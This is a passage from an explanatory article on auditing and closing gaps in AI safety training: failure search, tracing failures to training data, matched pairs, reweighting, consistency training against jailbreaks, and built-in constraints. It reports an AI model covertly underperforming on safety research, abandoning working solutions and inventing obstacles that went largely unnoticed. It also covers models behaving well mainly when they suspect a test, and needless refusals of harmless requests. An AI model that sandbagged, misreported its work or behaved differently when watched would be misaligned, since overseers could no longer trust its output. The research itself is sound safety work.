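| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

SURF keeps the worst answers it can find, so its scores don't measure failure rates in ordinary use. A score of 100 means that all 75 final results were failures. A low score could mean that the model is robust or that the search missed its weaknesses.

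To check that the failures were not flukes, the researchers reworded the top prompts 20 times each and sampled 100 answers to every version. The models generally still failed tens of percent of the time, except in the mathematics experiment. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts to its models greatly reduced the failures. An audit should therefore include the system prompt that users will encounter, and be repeated whenever that prompt changes. The study tested only single questions and answers, so it doesn't cover long conversations or models with tools.

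### Tracing failures to training data with TURF

Once SURF has found a failure, a second program, TURF, searches the training data for its source. Murray and colleagues therefore used TURF on Tülu 3, an open model whose training data is public. A language model first writes ten short descriptions of each training prompt and ten of each response. TURF then sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups of similar meaning.

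For each failure, one judge writes descriptions of the bad response without seeing the rubric, and another uses the rubric to choose the three that best explain what went wrong. For each of these, TURF retrieves the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training responses and counts how many of their prompts belong to each group. The suspected trigger is the attribute of the failing prompt whose group has the highest count.

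Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with code, even when they had nothing to do with programming. TURF traced this to formal vocabulary in the prompts, with a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset. The data contained plenty of formal language and questions unrelated to code, but few prompts that combined the two.

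A very small part of the training data can have a large effect. Tülu 3 sometimes said that other companies' models came from Ai2, the institute that made Tülu 3, though only 220 of its 940,000 training prompts (about 0.02%) taught it about its own origin. Little else in the data would have taught it who made other models, which fits the earlier result that a penalty's effect depends on its share of the data relative to whatever opposes it.

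TURF's count shows a correlation, and a prompt attribute can score highly just because it is common throughout the data. Comparing each count with the attribute's overall frequency would help. Retraining gives stronger evidence. Tülu 3 was trained on about 250 prompts that included a question about when someone invented something they hadn't, with responses that corrected the error. The model then wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When the researchers trained new models with fewer of these corrections, or with added examples of true inventions, the models rejected fewer true facts. They still rejected false ones over 90% of the time.

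### Matched pairs

TURF can suggest that a cue matters, and a matched-pair test can confirm it without access to the training data. The tester writes two versions of each prompt that differ only in the cue, so a consistent difference in the answers probably comes from the cue.

Murray and colleagues reformatted 1,500 logic questions to match the layout of one of Tülu 3's training datasets, whose prompts mostly called for short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. The same change had little effect on Qwen2-7B, which had different training data. This suggests that the new layout didn't simply make the questions harder for any model.

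Pairs also simplify the statistics. Suppose a tester runs 200 harmful requests with and without tools. The model fails only with tools on 14 requests and only without tools on four, and the two versions give the same result on the rest. The failure rate is 5 percentage points higher with tools. If tools made no difference, each of the 18 changed results would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the tester should also sample several answers to each version.

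Testing one cue at a time can miss an interaction between two. For that, each request needs four versions. Suppose the model's violation rates are:

| | No tools | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 4% |
| Turkish | 3% | 20% |

If the effects were additive, the rate for Turkish with tools would be 3 + 4 − 1 = 6%. The remaining 14 percentage points are the interaction. The same calculation predicted the rate for the missing combination, but the tester can now check the prediction because they have written the missing prompts.

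*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on matched coding tasks, framed as either safety research or capabilities research, after OpenAI staff noticed the model abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles during safety research. The model completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

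A coding test without the safety framing would have missed this problem. A count of refusals would have missed it too, because the model did not say that it was doing worse work. OpenAI's monitoring systems also mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

The framing may have changed more than one thing. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and many people would find some of the tasks questionable, such as teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. A further set of pairs could separate the effect of the research type from that of ethical doubts by comparing harmless safety research with equally harmless capabilities research.

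### "This is a test" as an attribute

Whether the model suspects it is being tested is another attribute, and it can combine with all the others. An audit may cover every language and tool and still include almost no cases in which the model believes the situation is real.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in one test. If an audit with 1,000 independent cases had the same rate, only 40 would show how the model behaves without that suspicion.

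| Cases in a clean audit | Number | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Model considers that it may be in a test | 960 | 0.3% |
| Model does not | 40 | 7.2% |

If the model suspected a test in only 10% of real conversations, the other 90% would fall in the last row, and the audit's 0.3% figure would not apply to them. To bound that row at 1%, the developer would need 299 clean cases in which the model did not suspect a test, which would take about 7,500 tests in total.

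The 96% figure does not show that the model behaved differently because of its suspicion. A model might consider the possibility of a test and carry on as usual, or it might raise the same suspicion just as often in real use, which would make the audit representative in this respect. In the remaining 4% of cases, the model may have suspected a test without writing it down, and these cases may be unusually short or simple.

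Testers can also use matched pairs, adding or removing signs of a test, such as invented company names or a task that is too convenient, and comparing both the model's suspicion and its behaviour. The results apply only if some versions are realistic enough to remove the suspicion, so prompts from real use are the best starting point.

Training data can have the same gap. If safety prompts look like tests and ordinary work doesn't, a penalty on harmful behaviour acts mainly on situations that resemble tests. A model could then satisfy the penalty by behaving well only in those situations, which would be a form of conditional misalignment triggered by signs that the situation is real. An audit can check for this gap by rating how test-like the penalty's training examples seem, then rating a sample of real conversations in the same way and comparing the two.

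## What narrows the gap, and at what cost?

Suppose an audit finds that harmful English requests with tools are rare in the safety data and that harmful Turkish requests with tools are missing. The developer can give the rare examples more weight, but must either create examples of the missing combination or find a constraint that works without them. These remedies can cause needless refusals, reduce accuracy, or teach the model to recognise artificial cases.

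### Giving rare groups more weight

If a combination makes up a share p of the data, multiplying the loss on its examples by q/p makes it count as if its share were q. Oversampling, which repeats the rare examples, has the same effect on average. In the worked example with an interaction weight, raising a combination's effective share from 0.0001 to 0.25 lowers its final bad-behaviour score from 2.97 to 0.115.

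Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, chooses the shares automatically. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), in which each group is a combination of medical tests, writes the objective as

min_f max_λ Σ_g λ_g L_g(f)

Here f is the model, L_g(f) is its average loss in group g, and the weights λ_g are non-negative and add up to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so training minimises the loss of the worst group.

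Suppose model A has a loss of 0.1 on chats and 0.9 on requests with tools, while model B has losses of 0.2 and 0.3. If 1% of the data involve tools, the average loss is 0.108 for A and 0.201 for B, so ordinary training would select A. Group DRO would select B because its worst group loss is 0.3, compared with 0.9 for A. But if one group contains so many unclear requests that its loss can't fall below 0.5, reducing any other group's loss below 0.5 doesn't improve the group DRO objective.

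*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) reports early experiments in which the objective alone did not help large networks. A large network can fit every training example, which brings the loss close to zero even in the worst group, but the networks still failed on new examples from the rare groups. When the researchers added a stronger penalty on the weights or stopped training early, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks.

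The model is more likely to memorise the examples of a combination when that combination is rare. In a dataset of 20,000 examples, a combination with a share of 0.0001 has two examples. Giving each of them 2,500 times the normal weight may teach the model little beyond those two prompts.

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) compares several methods by their accuracy on the worst group. JTT, or "just train twice", does not need group labels for the training data. It trains one model, then trains another with more weight on the examples the first model got wrong.

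| Dataset | Reweighting by group | Group DRO | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 87.6% | 91.4% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | 84.3% | 88.9% | 81.1% |
| MultiNLI | 69.6% | 77.7% | 72.6% |
| CivilComments | 72.0% | 70.0% | 69.3% |

Such comparisons can overstate the benefit of the special methods. *Contextures* (2025) describes an argument that reweighting looked better in earlier work only because researchers had not tuned ordinary training enough. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that results also depend on how the data is divided into groups. Some divisions improved results, while others lowered worst-group accuracy below that of ordinary training.

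Giving a group extra weight does not add variety within it either. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested methods on Waterbirds after a moderate change in the mix of species within the smallest group, and most lost worst-group accuracy. If a developer repeats the same ten harmful English requests with tools, the model could likewise handle those ten and fail on others.

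Reweighting multiplies the loss on existing examples, so it cannot help a combination that has none. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) shows that group DRO gives no direct control over a group missing from its list. A model can be optimal for the listed groups and still do worse on the missing one than a model trained on the plain average loss.

### Covering every pair with eight examples

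To fill the gaps, a developer first has to decide which combinations to create. A covering array is a list of examples in which every setting of every t attributes appears at least once. For pairs of the three attributes in the running example, four examples are enough:

| Example | Harmful | Tools | Not in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
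| 4 | no | yes | yes |

Any two columns contain all four settings: no-no, no-yes, yes-no and yes-yes.

The same method covers every pair setting of 20 attributes with eight examples. Every attribute is "no" in the first example. Each attribute is then "yes" in exactly four of the other seven, and no two attributes share the same four. There are 35 ways to choose four examples from seven, so the method works for up to 35 attributes.

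This works because any two attributes appear in all four combinations. Two choices of four examples out of seven must overlap, which gives yes-yes. Because the choices differ, each also includes an example that the other leaves out, which gives yes-no and no-yes. The first example gives no-no.

Pairwise coverage still omits most full combinations. The four-example array has no harmful Turkish request with tools. If the attributes contributed separately to the score, the other scores would determine the missing one:

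s(1,1,1) = ½[s(1,1,0) + s(1,0,1) + s(0,1,1) − s(0,0,0)]

Any interaction could make this prediction wrong. The developer could instead cover larger combinations, but that takes more examples. If each example sets 20 yes-or-no attributes at random, 24 examples bring the expected number of missing pair settings below one. Reaching the same threshold takes 69 examples for triples and about 14.5 million for combinations of all 20 attributes.

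#### Presence is not weight

If eight examples are added to a safety dataset of 100,000, some pair settings appear in only about 0.00001 of the data. At that frequency, the penalty in the worked example lowers the bad-behaviour score from 3 to 2.997.

The developer can instead use each row of the array as a template for 1,250 different prompts. Every pair setting then makes up at least 1.1% of the 110,000 examples, and the score falls to 1.40. This takes 10,000 new examples instead of eight.

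If a pair setting occurs in only one row, all 1,250 of its prompts share the same values for the other 18 attributes. The model could then learn to refuse because of one of those values. The developer can reduce this risk by making a new array for each batch of prompts, with the attributes assigned to different columns.

### Generating scenarios

A language model can write the prompts for an array. Some alignment researchers propose a more ambitious version, in which software generates scenarios about decisions that rarely come up in chats or short tasks, such as whether to evade human control and how a model should reason about its own goals. The software would also vary details that should not matter, such as the setting and the length of the conversation. The researchers hope that a few direct examples will be more reliable than what a model picks up from everyday tasks.

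OpenAI's experiment with conversations that rewarded beneficial traits comes close to testing this idea. But adding conversations about health alone also improved behaviour in other subjects, so the experiment doesn't show that the breadth of the scenarios caused the improvement.

Invented scenarios can also look artificial, and a model trained on them may learn to behave well only in artificial situations, as with safety prompts that resemble tests. Some researchers believe that training of this kind made Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at recognising evaluations, but showing this would require a controlled comparison.

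A developer can check whether generated prompts look artificial by mixing them with real ones and having a classifier, or the model itself, try to tell them apart. If the classifier does no better than chance, the generated prompts are at least not obviously artificial. If it is nearly always right, good results on other generated prompts are weak evidence of how the model will behave in real use.

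Each new prompt also needs a good response to train on. People can write these responses, but this is slow, and the responses become outdated when the developer changes the rules. If the model already responds well to a simpler version of the prompt, the developer can use that response as the target.

### Asking for the same answer with and without a cue

Consistency training uses pairs of prompts. The clean prompt contains a request, and the wrapped prompt adds something that should not change the answer, such as the user's opinion or a role-play designed to get around a refusal. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of the method.

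In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first answers the clean prompt. Training then makes the same answer more likely after the wrapped prompt, by minimising

−E[ log p_θ(y_clean | x_wrapped) ]

where y_clean is the model's own earlier answer. Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's internal activity h instead of its answers:

E_{t,l} ‖ h_θ(x_wrapped) − h_0(x_clean) ‖²

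Here h_0 is the original model's activity, which training treats as a fixed target. The average is over every layer l and every token t in the ending that the two prompts share.

Both methods extend a constraint from a combination the model handles well to one it doesn't. Suppose the model violates the constraint on 1% of clean prompts, and wrapping a prompt changes whether the model refuses or complies in 2% of cases. The model then violates the constraint on at most 3% of wrapped prompts. The developer can measure the 2% only on known wrappers, so the bound doesn't cover new ones.

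The methods can also spread bad behaviour. If the model answers the clean version of a harmful request, consistency training teaches it to answer the wrapped version too. Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only requests that the model refused when clean and answered when wrapped, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

#### Fewer successful attacks, more needless refusals

On Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT reduced the attack success rate on one test set from 67.8% to 2.9%. That set included types of attack that were not in the training data. The next table gives averages over two sets of attacks and over two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

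| Training | Successful attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

BCT blocked far more attacks than ACT but also refused more harmless requests. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how common each kind of request is. Suppose a million requests include 1,000 attacks and 10,000 harmless requests that look harmful. At the rates in the table, BCT would stop 324 more attacks than ACT and refuse 1,280 more harmless requests, or about four more harmless requests refused for each extra attack stopped. Those refusals may be justified if the attacks seek instructions to make a weapon, but may not be if they seek mild insults.

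Needless refusals may be less common in practice, because Irpan and colleagues did not use the usual method of preventing them, which is to train models to answer harmless requests that look harmful. They also found BCT settings with which the models refused fewer harmless requests, but the safety gains were smaller.

#### Ignoring a cue when it is right

A cue can be misleading in one prompt and useful in another. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tests whether models learn the difference. The researchers trained two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,213 multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer. They compared BCT and ACT with two newer methods, one that matches the model's attention patterns and one that uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the suggested answer equally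 often with and without the suggestion.

All four methods reduced the influence of wrong suggestions, but they reduced the influence of correct ones about as much. On Gemma, the drop for correct suggestions was 1.10 to 1.32 times the drop for wrong ones. This isn't surprising, because a model can minimise each of the four losses by ignoring the suggestion.

Context may also matter in safety training. A hospital pharmacist can have good reason to ask about a lethal dose, and a model that has learned to ignore everything around a request may refuse to answer. Access to tools matters too, since a model with an email account has to take precautions that a chat model doesn't need.

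The methods also depended on the position of the suggestion, which always came before the question during training. When Gupta and colleagues moved wrong suggestions to the end of the prompt, ACT and the attention method removed less than a tenth of their influence. In a comparison on Llama that matched how strongly the original model followed the suggestions, ACT removed 82% of their influence when they came before the answer options and only 17% when they came after. The questions and the kind of cue were familiar, so changing the position was enough to create a coverage gap.

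Gupta and colleagues then ran BCT with suggestions in four positions. The fix now worked at the end of the prompt in both models, but in Llama it became half as strong at the front, where it had been strongest. This may be because the same number of examples now had to cover four positions.

The pathway that carries suggestions to the answer also remained in use after training. The researchers reset a few attention heads, which move information between tokens, to the activity they would have had without the suggestion. This corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors that suggestions caused, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. A cue that the training didn't cover can therefore still affect the answer through the old pathway.

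The experiments used only small models that answer with a single letter. Larger models that reason before answering may learn finer distinctions. Rewarding correct answers instead of consistent ones may also help. Gupta and colleagues cite a reinforcement-learning study in which suggestions were right half the time and the reward depended on the correct answer. The trained models still performed well when the suggestion was right.

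### Labelling equal answers as equal

Preference training can teach a model to favour the wrong feature of a response. If people usually prefer the more accurate answer, and accurate answers are usually longer, the model may learn to favour longer answers. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove that this can persist even with unlimited data from the same source, because the additional data contains the same correlation.

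Their remedy, tie training, adds pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in features that should not matter. The developer chooses the "winner" of each tie at random and uses the ordinary DPO loss. If m is the model's preference for one response over the other, the average loss over the two possible labels is

−½[ log σ(m) + log σ(−m) ]

This loss is 1.13 at m = 2 and reaches its minimum of 0.69 at m = 0. Training on ties therefore pushes the model towards rating the two responses equally. The features that make a response good are the same in both responses, so their weights receive no direct gradient.

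In the simplest version of the theory, the weight on irrelevant features shrinks to at most the following fraction of its original size:

αv / (αv + (1 − α)v_tie)

Here α is the share of ordinary comparisons in the training data, v measures how much the irrelevant features differ within ordinary pairs, and v_tie measures how much they differ within ties. If a quarter of the pairs are ties and v_tie is five times v, the fraction is 0.75/(0.75 + 1.25), or 0.375.

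The formula assumes a linear model and small preferences, but the effect also appeared in a small language model that Moya and colleagues trained to recommend hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better, but details such as the building's age were strongly correlated with quality in the training data.

| Test data | Accuracy without ties | Accuracy with ties |
|---|---|---|
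| Same correlations as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| No correlation | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Reversed correlations | 64.2% | 86.7% |

Ties can reduce a model's reliance on features that nobody has listed, as long as some tied responses happen to differ in them. This is useful when an audit's list of attributes is incomplete.

A DPO pair compares two responses to the same prompt, so a feature of the prompt alone, such as its language, drops out of the comparison. Refusing and complying are not equally good responses to a harmful request, so the developer can't label them a tie. Tie training can teach a model not to favour long answers, but it can't directly teach it to refuse the same request in Turkish as in English. Consistency training can teach this, provided that the two versions of the request differ only in language.

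#### Choosing the most useful ties

The gradient from a tie is proportional to tanh(m/2), so a tie has no effect if the model is already indifferent. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a model on ordinary preferences first, then chooses the ties on which it has the strongest preference. Choosing the ties requires only running the model on each pair.

In a hotel task with 500 ties, accuracy when the correlations were reversed was 92.1% with chosen ties and 74.6% with random ones. A second task paired safe and unsafe responses, and the safe response usually had more emojis in the training data and fewer in the test. Accuracy there was 68.4% with chosen ties and 59.3% with random ones.

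These tests used features that the researchers could change without affecting quality. In real preference data, it's harder to be sure that two responses are equally good. A judge who slightly favours confident answers might label a confident wrong answer and a hesitant correct one as a tie, and training on that tie would then teach the model to be indifferent to correctness.

### Computing a penalty away from the data

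A developer can also compute a penalty at inputs that are not in the training data. Monotonicity is a simple example. Suppose a network rates the danger of a request from several numbers, and the rating should never fall as the quantity of a toxic chemical rises. If f(x) is the rating and x₁ the quantity, the penalty is

E_{x∼Q}[ max(0, −∂f/∂x₁) ]

The penalty is positive wherever the rating falls as the quantity rises. It needs no correct rating for x, so the developer can choose the distribution Q.

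*Monotonicity Regularization* (2022) shows that the choice of Q determines where the property holds, and that earlier methods produced networks that were monotonic in only a small part of the input space. Training points miss the space between and around them. When there are many inputs, random points rarely fall where the data are. If the data occupy the middle half of the range of each of 100 inputs, a random point falls in that region with a probability of about one in 10³⁰. To address both problems, the paper uses mixtures of training points and random points.

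Even a penalty computed across the whole range may not remove every violation. In *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026), Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon fitted an increasing curve to 100 noisy observations. They applied each constraint at 200 points, then checked the result at 10,000. The true curve fell slightly in the middle, so every method had to give up some accuracy to satisfy the constraint.

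| Method | Runs with no violation found | Average error on the data |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 of 100 | 0.078 |
| Ordinary penalty | 2 of 100 | 0.092 |
| Penalty with adjustable multipliers | 73 of 100 | 0.093 |
| Neural slack variables | 100 of 100 | 0.096 |
| Monotonic by construction | 100 of 100 | 0.085 |

The violations under the ordinary penalty were small and affected about 0.6% of the points on average. They arose partly because the penalty has no gradient where the network already satisfies the constraint, so later training steps can push the curve back into violation before the penalty has any effect.

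Neural slack variables keep a gradient in place by adding a second network, s, whose output is always positive. Training minimises

½ E[ (∂f/∂x − s(x))² ]

along with the ordinary loss. The second network learns a valid slope for every point, and the main network learns to match it. The match is never perfect, so the main network continues to receive a gradient even where its slope is already positive. The method took about 38% longer to train than the ordinary penalty in this experiment. The check at 10,000 points also falls short of a proof that no violation exists between them.

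These methods are hard to apply to language models. A random string of tokens is rarely a request anyone would send, and a mixture of two prompts is usually nonsense. The developer could have a language model write unlabelled prompts instead, but this brings back the problem of making generated prompts realistic.

### Building the constraint into the model

A network can satisfy some constraints for every possible input because of how its developer built it. For example, consider

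f(x) = v · a(wx + b)

where the function a never decreases. The slope of f is v · w times the slope of a. If v and w can't be negative, the slope of f can't be negative either. The same argument applies to a network with many layers, and it doesn't depend on the training data. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, contrast this with penalties on dataset samples, which enforce monotonicity only on inputs like the training data.

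The restriction can also rule out good solutions. If every weight is non-negative and the activation function a is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the network's curve can only bend upwards, so it can't represent a risk that rises quickly and then levels off. Sartor and colleagues prove that four layers are enough to approximate any monotonic function if the developer alternates between activation functions that level off at opposite ends. In the experiment by Wiedemann and colleagues, a built-in constraint fitted the data better than any other constrained method.

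The main limitation is that someone has to write the property as a formula, which is easy for "the rating never falls as the quantity rises" but not for "do not help with fraud". A penalty on the overlap of all feature pairs also needs no examples, but as in the earlier experiments on experts and features, controlling a network's geometry doesn't guarantee safe answers.

Developers can build more useful constraints into the software around a language model. If the email program sends nothing until the user approves it, the model can't send an email without approval in any language or under any role-play. The rule covers every combination of the other attributes without any training examples. But it doesn't stop a user from approving a forged prescription, and it makes every harmless email slower to send. A rule against all emails to pharmacies would stop the forgery but also block a patient's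 request for a renewal.

### Teaching reasons as well as cases

Training on general principles could reduce the number of cases a developer has to cover. Anthropic's constitutional AI and OpenAI's deliberative alignment both use written principles during training. In one step, the model receives a prompt and a principle, and writes a response that follows the principle. Training then makes that response more likely when the model receives the prompt without the principle.

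This is similar to BCT, except that the developer removes a helpful instruction instead of adding a misleading cue. The training loss still acts only on the prompts in the dataset, so any advantage must come from what the model learns. For example, "A forged prescription lets someone take a dangerous drug without a doctor's check" is a reason to refuse in any language, with or without tools.

The evidence for this advantage is indirect. Training on OpenAI's health conversations improved behaviour in other subjects, but the reward scored the model's behaviour, so the result doesn't show that the model learned the reasons for it. Including reasoning in the training data reduced conditional misalignment in the earlier tests of inoculation prompts, but most of that improvement may have come from changes in the answers.

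A direct test would train two models on the same English prompts and decisions, but include the reasons for those decisions in only one model's training data. The other model would need extra text of similar length, because response length has distorted other results on how misalignment spreads. Researchers would then test both models on requests in Turkish that involve tools, including requests to forge a prescription and to renew a real one. A model that had learned the reasons should refuse the forgery and help with the renewal, while one that had only become more cautious would refuse both.
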